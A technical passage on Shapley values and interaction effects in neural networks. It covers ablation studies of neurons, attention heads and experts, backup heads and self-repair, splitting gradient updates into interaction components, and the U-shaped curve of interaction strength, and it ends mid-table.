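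Janizek found the method faster than earlier ones when there are many variables. It still needs a baseline, as well as a network with useful second derivatives. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. *SmoothHess* (2023) smooths the network by averaging it over small random changes to the input, then estimates the smoothed network's second derivatives from ordinary gradients. Time and memory grow with the square of the number of input variables, and an ImageNet photograph has about 10¹⁰ pairs of variables.

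## Interactions between neurons, attention heads and other components

The players can also be parts of the network, such as neurons, image filters or attention heads (the units in a transformer that move information between words). The input then stays intact, and the analyst removes a player by ablating it, which means overwriting its output while the rest of the network runs as usual. The weights stay fixed because retraining the network for every subset of players would take too much computation.

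Zero ablation replaces a unit's output with zero, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its value on another input. The value function can be a single output or a score for a whole dataset, such as accuracy. By linearity, a unit's Shapley value for accuracy is the average of its Shapley values on the individual examples, so a unit that helps on half of them and hurts equally on the rest gets a value of zero.

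### Shapley values for single units

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by their contribution to its accuracy on ImageNet. They removed filters in random orders by mean ablation. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, they counted the contributions of the filters not yet removed as zero, because a network with few working filters classifies almost nothing correctly. A filter on its own therefore adds almost no accuracy, and nearly all the accuracy comes from interactions between filters.

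Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The scores also helped repair a smaller network (2,976 filters) that classifies faces by gender. Removing the filters that most reduced its accuracy on a demographically balanced test set raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. In another test, removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 cut the success rate of an adversarial attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, although an attacker who knew about the change could still design a new attack.

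Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the same idea to three kinds of network under the name Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis. They first studied small classifiers of handwritten digits, ablating hidden neurons by setting them to zero. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, penalising large weights during training concentrated the computation in fewer neurons. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with the penalty, but only to 50% in those trained without it.

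The largest network studied was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 experts, which are subnetworks that a router switches on as needed. Sampling 1,000 orders took almost nine days on one GPU. The model solved about 65% of a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest arithmetic scores reduced its accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced it to zero.

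The last network uses 1,987 filters to generate pictures of faces. The value function's output was the whole image, so each filter received a Shapley value for every pixel. When Dixit and colleagues removed a cluster of filters responsible for teeth, the network generated closed-lip smiles, and when they removed a cluster for brown hair, it generated blond people.

Neither study reports interactions between units. Dixit and colleagues note that individual contributions can't show whether two neurons have overlapping functions and leave the analysis of pairs to future work.

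### Two redundant neurons

Suppose neurons A and B detect the same edge, and the output is 6 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Each neuron has a dividend of 6, and the pair's dividend is −6, negative as with the redundant patches earlier. Each neuron's Shapley value is 3, which distinguishes it from a neuron that has no effect, but only the pair's dividend shows that A and B are substitutes.

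The following games all have an output of 6 when both neurons are present:

| Relation | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Pair's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Each adds 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In a network with many other units, researchers usually measure a pair's interaction with four runs: the intact network, the network without A, without B, and without both. This gives

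$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{A\}) - v(N \setminus \{B\}) + v(N \setminus \{A,B\}) = I^{(n-2)}(A,B),$$

the multi-order interaction in the largest context, which cannot show how the pair behaves when many other units are absent.

Many papers instead take the damage from removing both units together and subtract the damage from removing each one alone. This reverses the sign, so redundancy comes out positive. Extended to larger groups, this calculation reverses the sign for groups with an even number of units and leaves it unchanged for odd ones. All signs below follow the table, with redundancy negative.

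### What joint ablations find in language models

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences that say an event lasted from one year to another. The value is the average score of the possible later years minus the average score of the other years. The players are the MLP blocks, numbered from 0, which process each word position separately. Removing MLP1 lowers the value by 0.374 and removing MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107. Their interaction is −0.216, so each partly compensates for the other's removal. MLP0 and MLP1 have an interaction of +0.286, which is consistent with MLP1 using MLP0's output.

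Interactions between large groups can be stronger still. A standard test sentence for GPT-2 small is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing these 26 heads lowers the score of the correct name relative to the other name by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is present but push the model towards the wrong name when it is removed.

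Butler and colleagues applied their tree-based estimator to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using accuracy on multiple-choice questions as the value. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Accounting for interactions allowed them to remove more heads than they could with an additive model.

In mixture-of-experts models like Mixtral, most sets of experts are never active together, so ablating random subsets tests unusual combinations. *SHAPE* (2026) scores experts using only the combinations that the router selects on a calibration dataset. These scores take less compute and are more realistic, but they are not Shapley values.

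Measuring interactions doesn't always improve on scoring components individually. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) ablated 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. For each of 16 prompts, it added up the pair interactions and compared the total with the error of the single-neuron prediction. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, so the paper keeps the additive ranking as a first approximation. This is reasonable for ranking neurons, but positive and negative interactions can cancel in the total, and testing pairs misses interactions among larger groups.

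### Some results have the wrong sign

Several recent papers seem to get the sign of an interaction wrong, confusing components that substitute for each other with components that need each other. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies attention heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Removing six important heads together did only 0.17 to 0.24 times as much damage as the separate removals added up. This result fits heads that all need each other, or a damage measure that saturates. The paper instead concludes that the heads compensate for one another, but a removed head can't compensate, and removing a whole set of substitutes should do more damage than the sum of the separate removals.

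Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (*Hedonic Neurons*, 2025) looked for cooperating neurons in three language models fine-tuned to judge how well documents match search queries. They ablated a neuron by restoring its weights from before fine-tuning, which isolates what fine-tuning added. Ablating the groups they found reduced performance on new data three to five times as much as ablating groups from standard clustering. They interpret positive pair scores as synergy, but their printed formula has an extra minus sign and gives +6 to the redundant pair in the table. The large drops in performance don't show whether the neurons in a group cooperate or substitute for each other, because removing a full set of substitutes is also unusually harmful.

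*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) computes dividends for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. The value of a set of heads is the joint entropy of the positions they attend to most, rather than the network's output. The dividends therefore measure whether heads attend in related ways, but don't directly measure how much worse the model performs without them. The dividend for pairs also has the opposite sign from the one given by the paper's general formula.

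A more serious problem is the sample size. Bouchaffra estimated the entropies from 500 examples and found that almost every pair of heads in BERT's first layer shares 6.215 units of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500. The estimator returns this value whenever every example gives each head a different symbol, even if the heads are unrelated, so the reported redundancy is probably an artefact. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when random heads were removed, but this doesn't validate the interactions.

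### Whether compensation makes the scores misleading

Ablating one unit changes the inputs of later units, which may then make up for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after the removal of one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads of Pythia-1B across a million tokens. For many heads in later layers, the repair restored only part of the lost effect. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether to attribute the output to the original layer or to the units that take over after its removal.

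In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remove three "name-mover" heads, which write the correct name to the output for the sentence about Mary and John. This lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight known backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. They also prove that no score based only on a unit's activation, derivative and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit.

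One way to look for backup heads is to remove the name movers first and then rank the other heads by how much their ablation effects grow. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions with the removed heads, across groups of every size, and takes only two extra runs per head to measure. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%. Evidence from other circuits is weaker. The ranking agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

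Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reply that nothing needs to switch on after an ablation. Some units already oppose the ablated unit in the intact network, and removing it also removes their opposition. Backups and such counterweights can look identical in an ablation test:

| Second unit | C alone | Second unit alone | Both | Cost of removing C | Pair's dividend |
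|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, active only without C | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Counterweight, subtracts 2 when C is active | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

In both games, C alone contributes 5, but removing it from the intact network lowers the output by only 3. The dividend of −2 accounts for the difference. The second unit's independent effect distinguishes the two cases. So does removing that unit from the intact network, which leaves the output unchanged if the unit is a backup and raises it by 2 if the unit is a counterweight.

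To test their explanation, Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the signal in one or two key neurons while four language models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, 52 of them against the key neurons and 16 with them. A backup unit that switches on only when the signal is weak enough would have stayed flat until that point. The study covers only one task and the single token that gives the verdict, so it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both backup and opposition in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve earlier text were removed one by one, the response of backup heads grew and the opposition from suppressing heads fell almost to zero.

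Compensation makes an ablation score a poor measure of what a unit contributes in the intact network, though the score can still show what the network would do without that unit. Shapley values don't solve this problem, because the backup in the table has a Shapley value of 1 although it is inactive whenever C is present. Reporting the dividends alongside the effect of each removal shows the compensation.

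### How the ablation method changes the game

Zeroing a neuron doesn't necessarily remove its information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. The midpoint, 2, doesn't favor either kind of statement. Setting the activation to 0 makes a true statement look more false than an actual false statement, and it strengthens the signal that a false statement is false. Ahmad and colleagues show that mean and resample ablation also change the signal by different amounts for different inputs.

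The measured effect of ablating components can depend heavily on the ablation method. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared zeroing a set of components with replacing their activations by those from another prompt. The effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852 in all five cases, and the paper treats the procedures as different operations rather than two estimates of the same quantity. By contrast, the interaction between MLP1 and MLP2 in GPT-2 was −0.216 with mean ablation and −0.194 with resampling, and all six pairs of early MLP blocks kept the same sign under both methods. Both methods took replacements from the same set of prompts, which may explain the agreement.

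The choice of ablation may also affect which heads count as backups. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' activations with those from prompts containing other names, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers barely changed in importance, and their interactions with the name movers were at most 0.02 in size. Before calling two units redundant, an analyst should therefore check that their interaction stays negative under a second kind of ablation.

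## Splitting one parameter update into independent and interaction components

The context-size identity holds for every game, so it holds whatever the network's weights are. When a training step changes the weights, both sides therefore change by the same amount. In 2021 Deng and colleagues used this to divide a parameter update into a part for the players' independent effects and a part for each interaction.

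### Differentiating the identity

Plain gradient descent on one example gives $\Delta W = -\eta\,g\,\partial v(N)/\partial W$, where $g = \partial L/\partial v(N)$. Write $U$, without brackets, for $v(\emptyset) + \sum_i \mu_i$, which is the sum of the dividends of the empty group and the single players. Putting the identity in place of $v(N)$ gives

$$\Delta W = \Delta W_U + \sum_{m=0}^{n-2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta W^{(m)}(i,j),$$

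$$\Delta W_U = -\eta\,g\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial W}, \qquad \Delta W^{(m)}(i,j) = -\eta\,g\,w^{(m)}\,\frac{\partial I^{(m)}(i,j)}{\partial W}.$$

The split is exact for any learning rate, because differentiation is linear and the factors $w^{(m)}$ depend only on $n$ and $m$. The identity must hold for all weights, because two functions that agree only at the current weights can have different derivatives there.

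The sum has $n(n-1)^2$ interaction components, one for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs at each of the $n-1$ context sizes. For a table row with 12 columns, this gives 1,452 components, of which 726 are distinct because the sum includes each pair in both orders. The 2021 paper gives the number of distinct components, $n(n-1)^2/2$, although its sum includes both copies.

The total for one context size has a simpler form. Let $\bar v_k$ be the average output over all masked inputs with exactly $k$ players present. If we draw $i$, $j$ and a context $S$ of size $m$ at random, then $S \cup \{i,j\}$ is a random set of $m+2$ players, and $S \cup \{i\}$ and $S \cup \{j\}$ are random sets of $m+1$. The average interaction over all pairs is therefore $\bar v_{m+2} - 2\bar v_{m+1} + \bar v_m$, and

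$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \Delta W^{(m)}(i,j) = -\eta\,g\,(n-1-m)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial W}\bigl(\bar v_{m+2} - 2\bar v_{m+1} + \bar v_m\bigr).$$

In the three-patch example, the averages are 0, 2/3, 7/3 and 11. The two context sizes contribute 2 × (7/3 − 4/3 + 0) = 2 and 1 × (11 − 14/3 + 2/3) = 7 to the output, as before. With 12 columns, 13 average gradients give the totals for all 11 context sizes, and a sample of masks of each size is enough to estimate these averages.

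### A network with two weights

Take the model $v = (w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2$ with inputs $x = (1,1)$, a baseline of zero and weights $w = (1,2)$. Its output is 9. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(v-10)^2$, so that $g = 9 - 10 = -1$, and let $\eta = 0.1$. Every gradient of an output term is then multiplied by 0.1:

| Term | Value | Gradient | Part of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent effects, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 5 | (2, 4) | (0.2, 0.4) |
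| Interaction, $2w_1w_2$ | 4 | (4, 2) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Full output | 9 | (6, 6) | (0.6, 0.6) |

With two players, the only context is the empty one, and $w^{(0)} = 1/2$. The interaction part is the sum of two components, each equal to (0.2, 0.1), one for each ordering of the pair.

The interaction accounts for only part of each weight's change. The first weight rises by 0.6, of which 0.2 comes from the independent effects and 0.4 from the interaction. The second weight also rises by 0.6, but 0.4 comes from the independent effects and 0.2 from the interaction.

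The lengths of the two parts don't sum to the length of the step. Each part has length 0.447, for a total of 0.894, but the step has length 0.849. The squared lengths sum to 0.4, while the step's squared length is 0.72, because the two parts point in similar directions. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) avoids this problem in a different decomposition, which separates the effect of the order of the training batches from the effect of their content. It splits the gradient into a part along one direction and a remainder at right angles to it, so the squared lengths sum correctly. Interaction components are generally not at right angles, so a claim that interactions make up half of a step needs to specify how that share is measured.

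Components can also cancel. If the weights are (1, −1) and the target is 1, the output is 0 and $g$ is again −1. The independent part of the update is (0.2, −0.2) and the interaction part is (−0.2, 0.2), so the weights don't change. Deng and colleagues (2025) take the average length of $\Delta W^{(m)}(i,j)$ over pairs as the learning strength $F^{(m)}$, and interpret a larger value as a stronger influence on the update. In this example, both parts have length 0.283 even though the total update is zero.

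### Gradients that training never computes

An ordinary training step computes one gradient at the unmasked input, (6, 6) in the example. The components also contain gradients at masked inputs, which are (2, 0) with only the first input present and (0, 4) with only the second. The independent part adds these two gradients and the interaction part subtracts them, so they cancel in the total. With any number of players, the masked gradients cancel in the same way, and only the gradient at the unmasked input remains.

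The baseline can therefore change every component without changing the step. In the table below, the baseline has the same value for both inputs, and the contribution of $v(\emptyset)$ has its own column:

| Baseline | From $v(\emptyset)$ | From independent effects | From the interaction | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 0.5 | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.35, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.05) | (0.6, 0.6) |
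| 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) |

When the baseline equals the input, masking changes nothing, so no player has any effect. $\Delta W_U$ still equals the whole step, because $U$ includes $v(\emptyset)$. Reporting the two contributions to $\Delta W_U$ separately is safer.

The fully masked input matters more as the number of players grows. Since $U = \sum_i v(\{i\}) - (n-1)\,v(\emptyset)$, the gradient of $v(\emptyset)$ enters $\Delta W_U$ with a coefficient of −11 for a row of 12 columns. A 2022 paper on multimodal models, which shares the name *SHAPE* with the expert-scoring method described earlier, warns that the prediction on an all-zero input is sensitive to details such as the network's initial weights. $\Delta W_U$ could easily have the same sensitivity.

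Averaging over several baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) does this for classifiers that take an image and a text. For each baseline, it computes the independent effects of the image and the text and their joint effect, then averages each effect over the baselines. The averages still add up exactly to the output minus the average baseline output, and differentiating them would also split the update exactly.

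If the players are neurons and the analyst uses mean ablation, the baseline depends on the weights. The analyst can hold the neurons' averages fixed or differentiate through them. These choices give different components, but the components add up to the same parameter update in both cases because the output of the intact network doesn't involve the baseline.

The 2021 paper describes the components as additional paths in backpropagation. I think this is misleading, because the network doesn't compute its output from interactions, and the factor $\partial v(N)/\partial I^{(m)}(i,j)$ in the paper's derivation is the coefficient $w^{(m)}$ from the identity.

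For comparison, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient along paths that do exist. They wanted to know why language models learn features that don't help to predict the next word. For a hidden state at one position in the text, they separate three parts of the gradient:

- Direct learning comes through that state from the prediction of the next word.
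- Pre-caching comes through that state from predictions further on.
- Circuit sharing comes from all paths that avoid the state. It can still change the state, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

These three parts also add up exactly to the full gradient. Because they follow real connections, Rofin and colleagues could block some of those connections and train again. Models without pre-caching never learned a synthetic task that required them to output the symbols that had most often followed an "A". An interaction component has no connection to cut, so to remove one from a step, we would have to compute it from masked inputs and subtract it.

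### Other ways to split the same step

Any terms that add up to $v(N)$ for all weights will split the update. If they are also linear in $v$, each component is a fixed weighted sum of masked gradients. Harsanyi dividends give the finest split,

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,g \sum_{S \subseteq N} \frac{\partial U(S)}{\partial W},$$

with 4,096 components for 12 columns. Shapley-Taylor scores with a maximum group size of 2 give $\Delta W_U$ and one component per pair, which is what remains after adding up the context sizes. Scores from k-SII and Faith-Shap work too, although their single-player components include corrections for interactions.

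Shapley values split the update by player. In the two-weight example, the values are 3 and 6 and their gradients are (4, 1) and (2, 5), so the two players' components are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5). Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, use this kind of split to change how a network trains. Their players are modalities, meaning kinds of input such as sound and text. One modality often dominates training, so they multiply each modality's component by its own factor before adding the components, and lower the factor for a modality that has become too strong. If every factor is 1, the sum is the ordinary update.

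Splitting the loss in proportion to Shapley values is much less informative. *Modality-Aware SAM* (Rajoli, Ma and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the loss by each modality's share of the total contribution. With shares of 1/3 and 2/3, the components in the example would be (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4). These add up to the step, but both point in the same direction as it, so they don't show which weights matter more for which player. The paper instead uses the shares to find the dominant modality and steer its part of the loss towards flatter minima.

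A gradient based on Shapley values can define a different training method instead of splitting the ordinary step. In *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, Li and Cui (2019) treat the inputs of a single neuron as players and propose a "Shapley gradient" for training. For each weight, it keeps only the derivative of the Shapley value of that weight's own input. In the example, this rule would keep 0.4 and 0.5, drop the other two entries, and produce a step of (0.4, 0.5) instead of (0.6, 0.6). The missing (0.2, 0.1) is half of the interaction part. Li and Cui found that networks trained this way still converged, in some settings faster than with the true gradient.

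The earlier paper *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) reverses the order, taking the gradient first and then decomposing it, as a function of the data, into parts for groups of inputs of each size. It uses functional ANOVA, which averages over the data distribution and needs no baseline. If dropout removes each input with probability $p$, the part for a group of $k$ inputs is multiplied by $(1-p)^k$, apart from a remainder that averages to zero. At $p = 0.5$, the factor is 1/2 for single inputs and 1/16 for groups of four. This supports the view that dropout slows the learning of large groups, but the result doesn't carry over directly to context sizes, since a pair's own dividend appears at every context size.

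### Batches, classes and optimisers

Real training differs from one plain gradient step on one example. Because of some of these differences, the components no longer add up to the parameter update unless we change how we define a component.

In a minibatch, each example defines its own game and has its own factor $g$, and the components of the batch update are the averages of the examples' components. In tabular data, columns 3 and 7 mean the same thing in every row, so we can average each pair's component separately. In text, the third and seventh words have little in common across sentences, so it makes more sense to average only the totals for each context size. Components of different examples can cancel, so the length of an average component is at most the average of the lengths. If training uses dropout, all the masked runs for one example must switch off the same neurons, or the terms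 won't add up to the output that produced the step.

If the loss depends on a score $z_c$ for each output class, the update is $-\eta \sum_c (\partial L/\partial z_c)\,\partial z_c(N)/\partial W$. We can decompose each class's score as a separate game and add the gradients of the components, weighted by $-\eta\,\partial L/\partial z_c$. Alternatively, we can decompose only the log-odds of the true class, which determine the loss by themselves. With two classes, both methods give the same components because the log-odds are the difference between the two scores. With three or more, they give the same total update but different components, because the log-odds involve a weighted mix of the wrong classes and the weights change when we mask the input.

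Many optimisers use momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of past gradients. This average is linear in the gradients, so we can keep a separate one for each component. Each component then also contains contributions from earlier examples.

**Adam.** Adam also divides each entry of the running average by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Squaring isn't linear, so running Adam on each component separately gives the wrong total. Rofin and colleagues instead keep a separate running average of the gradient for each component and divide all of them by the same number, computed from the full gradient. On Adam's first step in the example, the divisor is 6 for both weights. With $\eta = 0.1$, the independent part is (0.033, 0.067), the interaction part is (0.067, 0.033) and the full step is (0.1, 0.1). Separate runs of Adam would give (0.1, 0.1)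 for each part, which adds up to (0.2, 0.2), twice the correct step.

The corrected components add up exactly, but they don't show what would have happened without the interaction. If the gradient had contained only the independent part, Adam would have moved both weights by 0.1. The optimiser can also change which contributions look important. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats training examples as the players and reports a correlation of only about 0.06 between an example's value under plain gradient descent and its value under Adam.

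**Weight decay** subtracts $\eta\lambda W$ from the weights at every step, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The subtraction doesn't depend on the output, so it forms its own component, but it still changes the interactions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it moves the example's weights by (−0.01, −0.02), which lowers both the independent effects and the interaction by about 2%. Lengerich and colleagues also found in experiments that weight decay doesn't specifically target interactions.

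### Share of the step and resulting change

An interaction's component is its share of the step. How much the step changes that interaction is a separate question, because all the other components move the same weights. For a small step, the change in any smooth function of the weights is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the step. For an interaction this gives

$$\Delta I^{(m)}(i,j) \approx -\eta\,g\,\frac{\partial I^{(m)}(i,j)}{\partial W} \cdot \frac{\partial v(N)}{\partial W},$$

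with an error of order $\eta^2$. A learning rate of 0.1 is too large for this approximation in the two-weight example, since the step takes the output from 9 to 17.64, far past the target of 10. With $\eta = 0.01$ the approximate changes are:

| | Change in independent effects | Change in interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the independent part of the step | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Caused by the interaction part | 0.16 | 0.20 |
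| Caused by the whole step | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Both exact changes are 0.367. Nearly half of the growth in the interaction comes from the part of the step we attributed to independent effects.

The two cross-effects of 0.16 are equal because both come from the same inner product. As a result, the interaction part raises the output by 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36, the same amount by which the whole step raises the interaction. This equality holds for every term under plain gradient descent. Dividing each term's amount by the total change of 0.72 gives shares that add up to 1, unlike the lengths, although a share can be negative.

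A full update can change an interaction in the opposite direction from the update's interaction component alone. Suppose a model with a single weight computes $v = w(3x_1 - x_1x_2)$, with $w = 1$ and both inputs equal to 1. The first input alone gives 3, the second alone gives 0, and both together give 2, so their interaction is −1. If $g = -1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the independent component of the step is +0.3 and the interaction component is −0.1. The interaction component alone would weaken the interaction to −0.9, but the full step raises $w$ to 1.2 and strengthens the interaction to −1.2.

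Component lengths also don't reliably show which context sizes have the fastest-changing interactions, because each component includes the factor $w^{(m)}$ and the change in $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ does not. Suppose there are 12 players, and a pair's interaction has the same gradient in the empty context as in the context of all ten other players. The step changes both interactions by the same amount, but the component for the empty context is 11 times as long as the other.

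A step on one example also changes interactions on others. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the effect of one training step on the predictions for another input, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to chatbots that refuse harmless requests. For a single output, the central quantity is

$$K(a,b) = \frac{\partial v(a)}{\partial W} \cdot \frac{\partial v(b)}{\partial W},$$

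where $v(a)$ is the output on input $a$. This is the empirical neural tangent kernel, and it measures how strongly training on $b$ moves the output on $a$. A step on the example $x$ changes the output on a masked version of another example, $x'_S$, by about $-\eta\,g\,K(x'_S, x)$. Interactions are linear in the masked outputs, so the change in an interaction on $x'$ is $-\eta\,g$ times the same interaction in a new game, whose value function is $K(x'_S, x)$.

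In the two-weight example with $x' = x$, the new game has the values 0, 12, 24 and 72. Its interaction is 72 − 12 − 24 = 36, and multiplying by 0.01 gives 0.36 again. If every player added a fixed amount to the kernel regardless of the others, the step would leave all interactions unchanged to first order. The kernel usually changes during training, so we have to recompute it. It stays almost constant only in very wide networks with suitable initial weights and very small learning rates.

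Rofin and colleagues measure the resulting changes over a whole training run. At each step, they take the inner product of each gradient component with the gradient of a feature's distance from its final value, then sum these products over the run. One of their networks learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that don't affect the next legal moves, the influence of direct learning had a 95% confidence interval of −4.69 to 2.74, and the influence of circuit sharing had one of 2.93 to 9.91. The network seems to have learned about these squares mainly because it uses the same weights at every position. The method requires training the network twice, since the final features are unknown during the first run.

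Interactions don't have this difficulty, because their definition doesn't refer to the finished network. We can compute $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ before and after a step and subtract. The subtraction needs no gradients, works with any optimiser and includes the higher-order effects, but it doesn't show which components of the step caused the change.

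## Why middle context sizes are predicted to be learned weakly, and what is measured

The identity behind the update components gives each interaction $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ a weight in the output, but the size of the interactions has to be measured. Deng and colleagues found in both of their papers that two players interact strongly when very few or nearly all of the other players are present, and weakly when about half are. They called this pattern the representation bottleneck in 2021 and the interaction bottleneck in 2025, and they offer a theorem that attributes it to training. The pattern has been observed in many networks, but the theorem's explanation is less well supported, because its algebra gives the same kind of curve for untrained functions.

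### The U-shaped curve

To compare context sizes, Deng and colleagues use the interaction strength

$$J^{(m)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\bigl|I^{(m)}(i,j \mid x)\bigr|}{\mathbb{E}_{m'}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\bigl|I^{(m')}(i,j \mid x)\bigr|},$$

where $x$ runs over a sample of inputs. In the three-patch example, the pairs' interactions average 1 in the empty context and 7 when the third patch is present, so $J^{(0)} = 0.25$ and $J^{(1)} = 1.75$. The values always average 1 over the context sizes. $J^{(m)}$ can therefore show how a network's interactions are spread over context sizes, but not whether one network has stronger interactions than another.

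For each image network, the experiment used 50 correctly classified images and 200 pairs of patches from each. The patches in a pair were at most two patches apart, because neighbours usually interact more strongly. There were 13 context sizes, from the empty context to the one with every other patch, and the joint effect was averaged over 100 random contexts of each size. This takes about 44 million masked inputs per network. For tables, the experiment used 100 rows and all pairs of columns. Repeated estimates differed by less than 5% on average with 100 contexts, and by less than 10% with 200 pairs.

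The 2021 paper covered convolutional networks for images and small networks for tables. Deng and colleagues later extended the measurements to transformers and to three-dimensional shapes:

| Data | Networks | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Images | AlexNet, VGG-16, several ResNets, GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Images | ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT, Swin | Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| 3D point clouds | DGCNN, GCNN, PointConv, PointNet, PointNet++ | ModelNet10, ShapeNet |
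| Text | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | SST-2, AG News, CoLA |
| Tables | Fully connected networks with 5 and 8 layers | Census income, television news |

They report the same U shape throughout. Interaction strength is typically high when $m$ is below about $0.1n$, low near $0.5n$, and high again above about $0.9n$. The curve appears early in training, by epoch 10 (ten passes through the training data), and changes little afterwards.

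One arm of the U can be higher than the other. In the 2021 measurements, interactions in large contexts were stronger for tables than for images. Deng and colleagues suggest that classifying an image depends mostly on small contexts, while classifying a table row depends mostly on large ones.

They also contrast networks with people. A person learns little from 5% of a photograph, they argue, and little more from an extra patch when 90% is already visible, so people rely on the middle range, where a network "usually extracts little information". The curve doesn't support this claim about networks. By the marginal-contribution property, if interactions are near zero in the middle range, each new patch adds about the same amount throughout that range, and this amount can be large. For example, a network that adds 0.1 to its output for every visible patch has no interactions at any context size,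 but it still gains 0.1 from each new patch in the middle range.

### A theorem about cancelling gradients

The explanation starts from the update component for a pair at context size $m$, which is $-\eta\,g\,w^{(m)}\,\partial I^{(m)}(i,j)/\partial W$ with $w^{(m)} = (n-1-m)/(n(n-1))$. The interaction is an average over contexts, so its gradient is an average too:

$$\frac{\partial I^{(m)}(i,j)}{\partial W} = \binom{n-2}{m}^{-1} \sum_{|S|=m} G_S, \qquad G_S = \frac{\partial \Delta v(i,j,S)}{\partial W}.$$

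The proof then treats the vectors $G_S$ as random. It assumes that each entry has mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every context size, and that the vectors for different contexts are independent.

Averaging $c$ independent numbers with mean zero divides their variance by $c$. Here $c = \binom{n-2}{m}$, so each entry of the averaged gradient has variance $\sigma^2/\binom{n-2}{m}$. The expected squared length of a vector with mean zero is the sum of the variances of its entries. If the network has $K$ weights, this gives

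$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\bigl\|\Delta W^{(m)}(i,j)\bigr\|^2 = K\,\bigl(\eta\,g\,w^{(m)}\bigr)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\binom{n-2}{m}}.$$

Taking the square root and dropping the factors that don't depend on $m$ gives the predicted learning strength:

$$F^{(m)} \propto \frac{n-m-1}{n(n-1)} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}.$$

For a table row with 12 columns, the values relative to the empty context are:

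| Context size $m$ | Number of contexts | Weight $w^{(m)}$ | Learning strength $F^{(m)}$ | $1/\sqrt{\text{contexts}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
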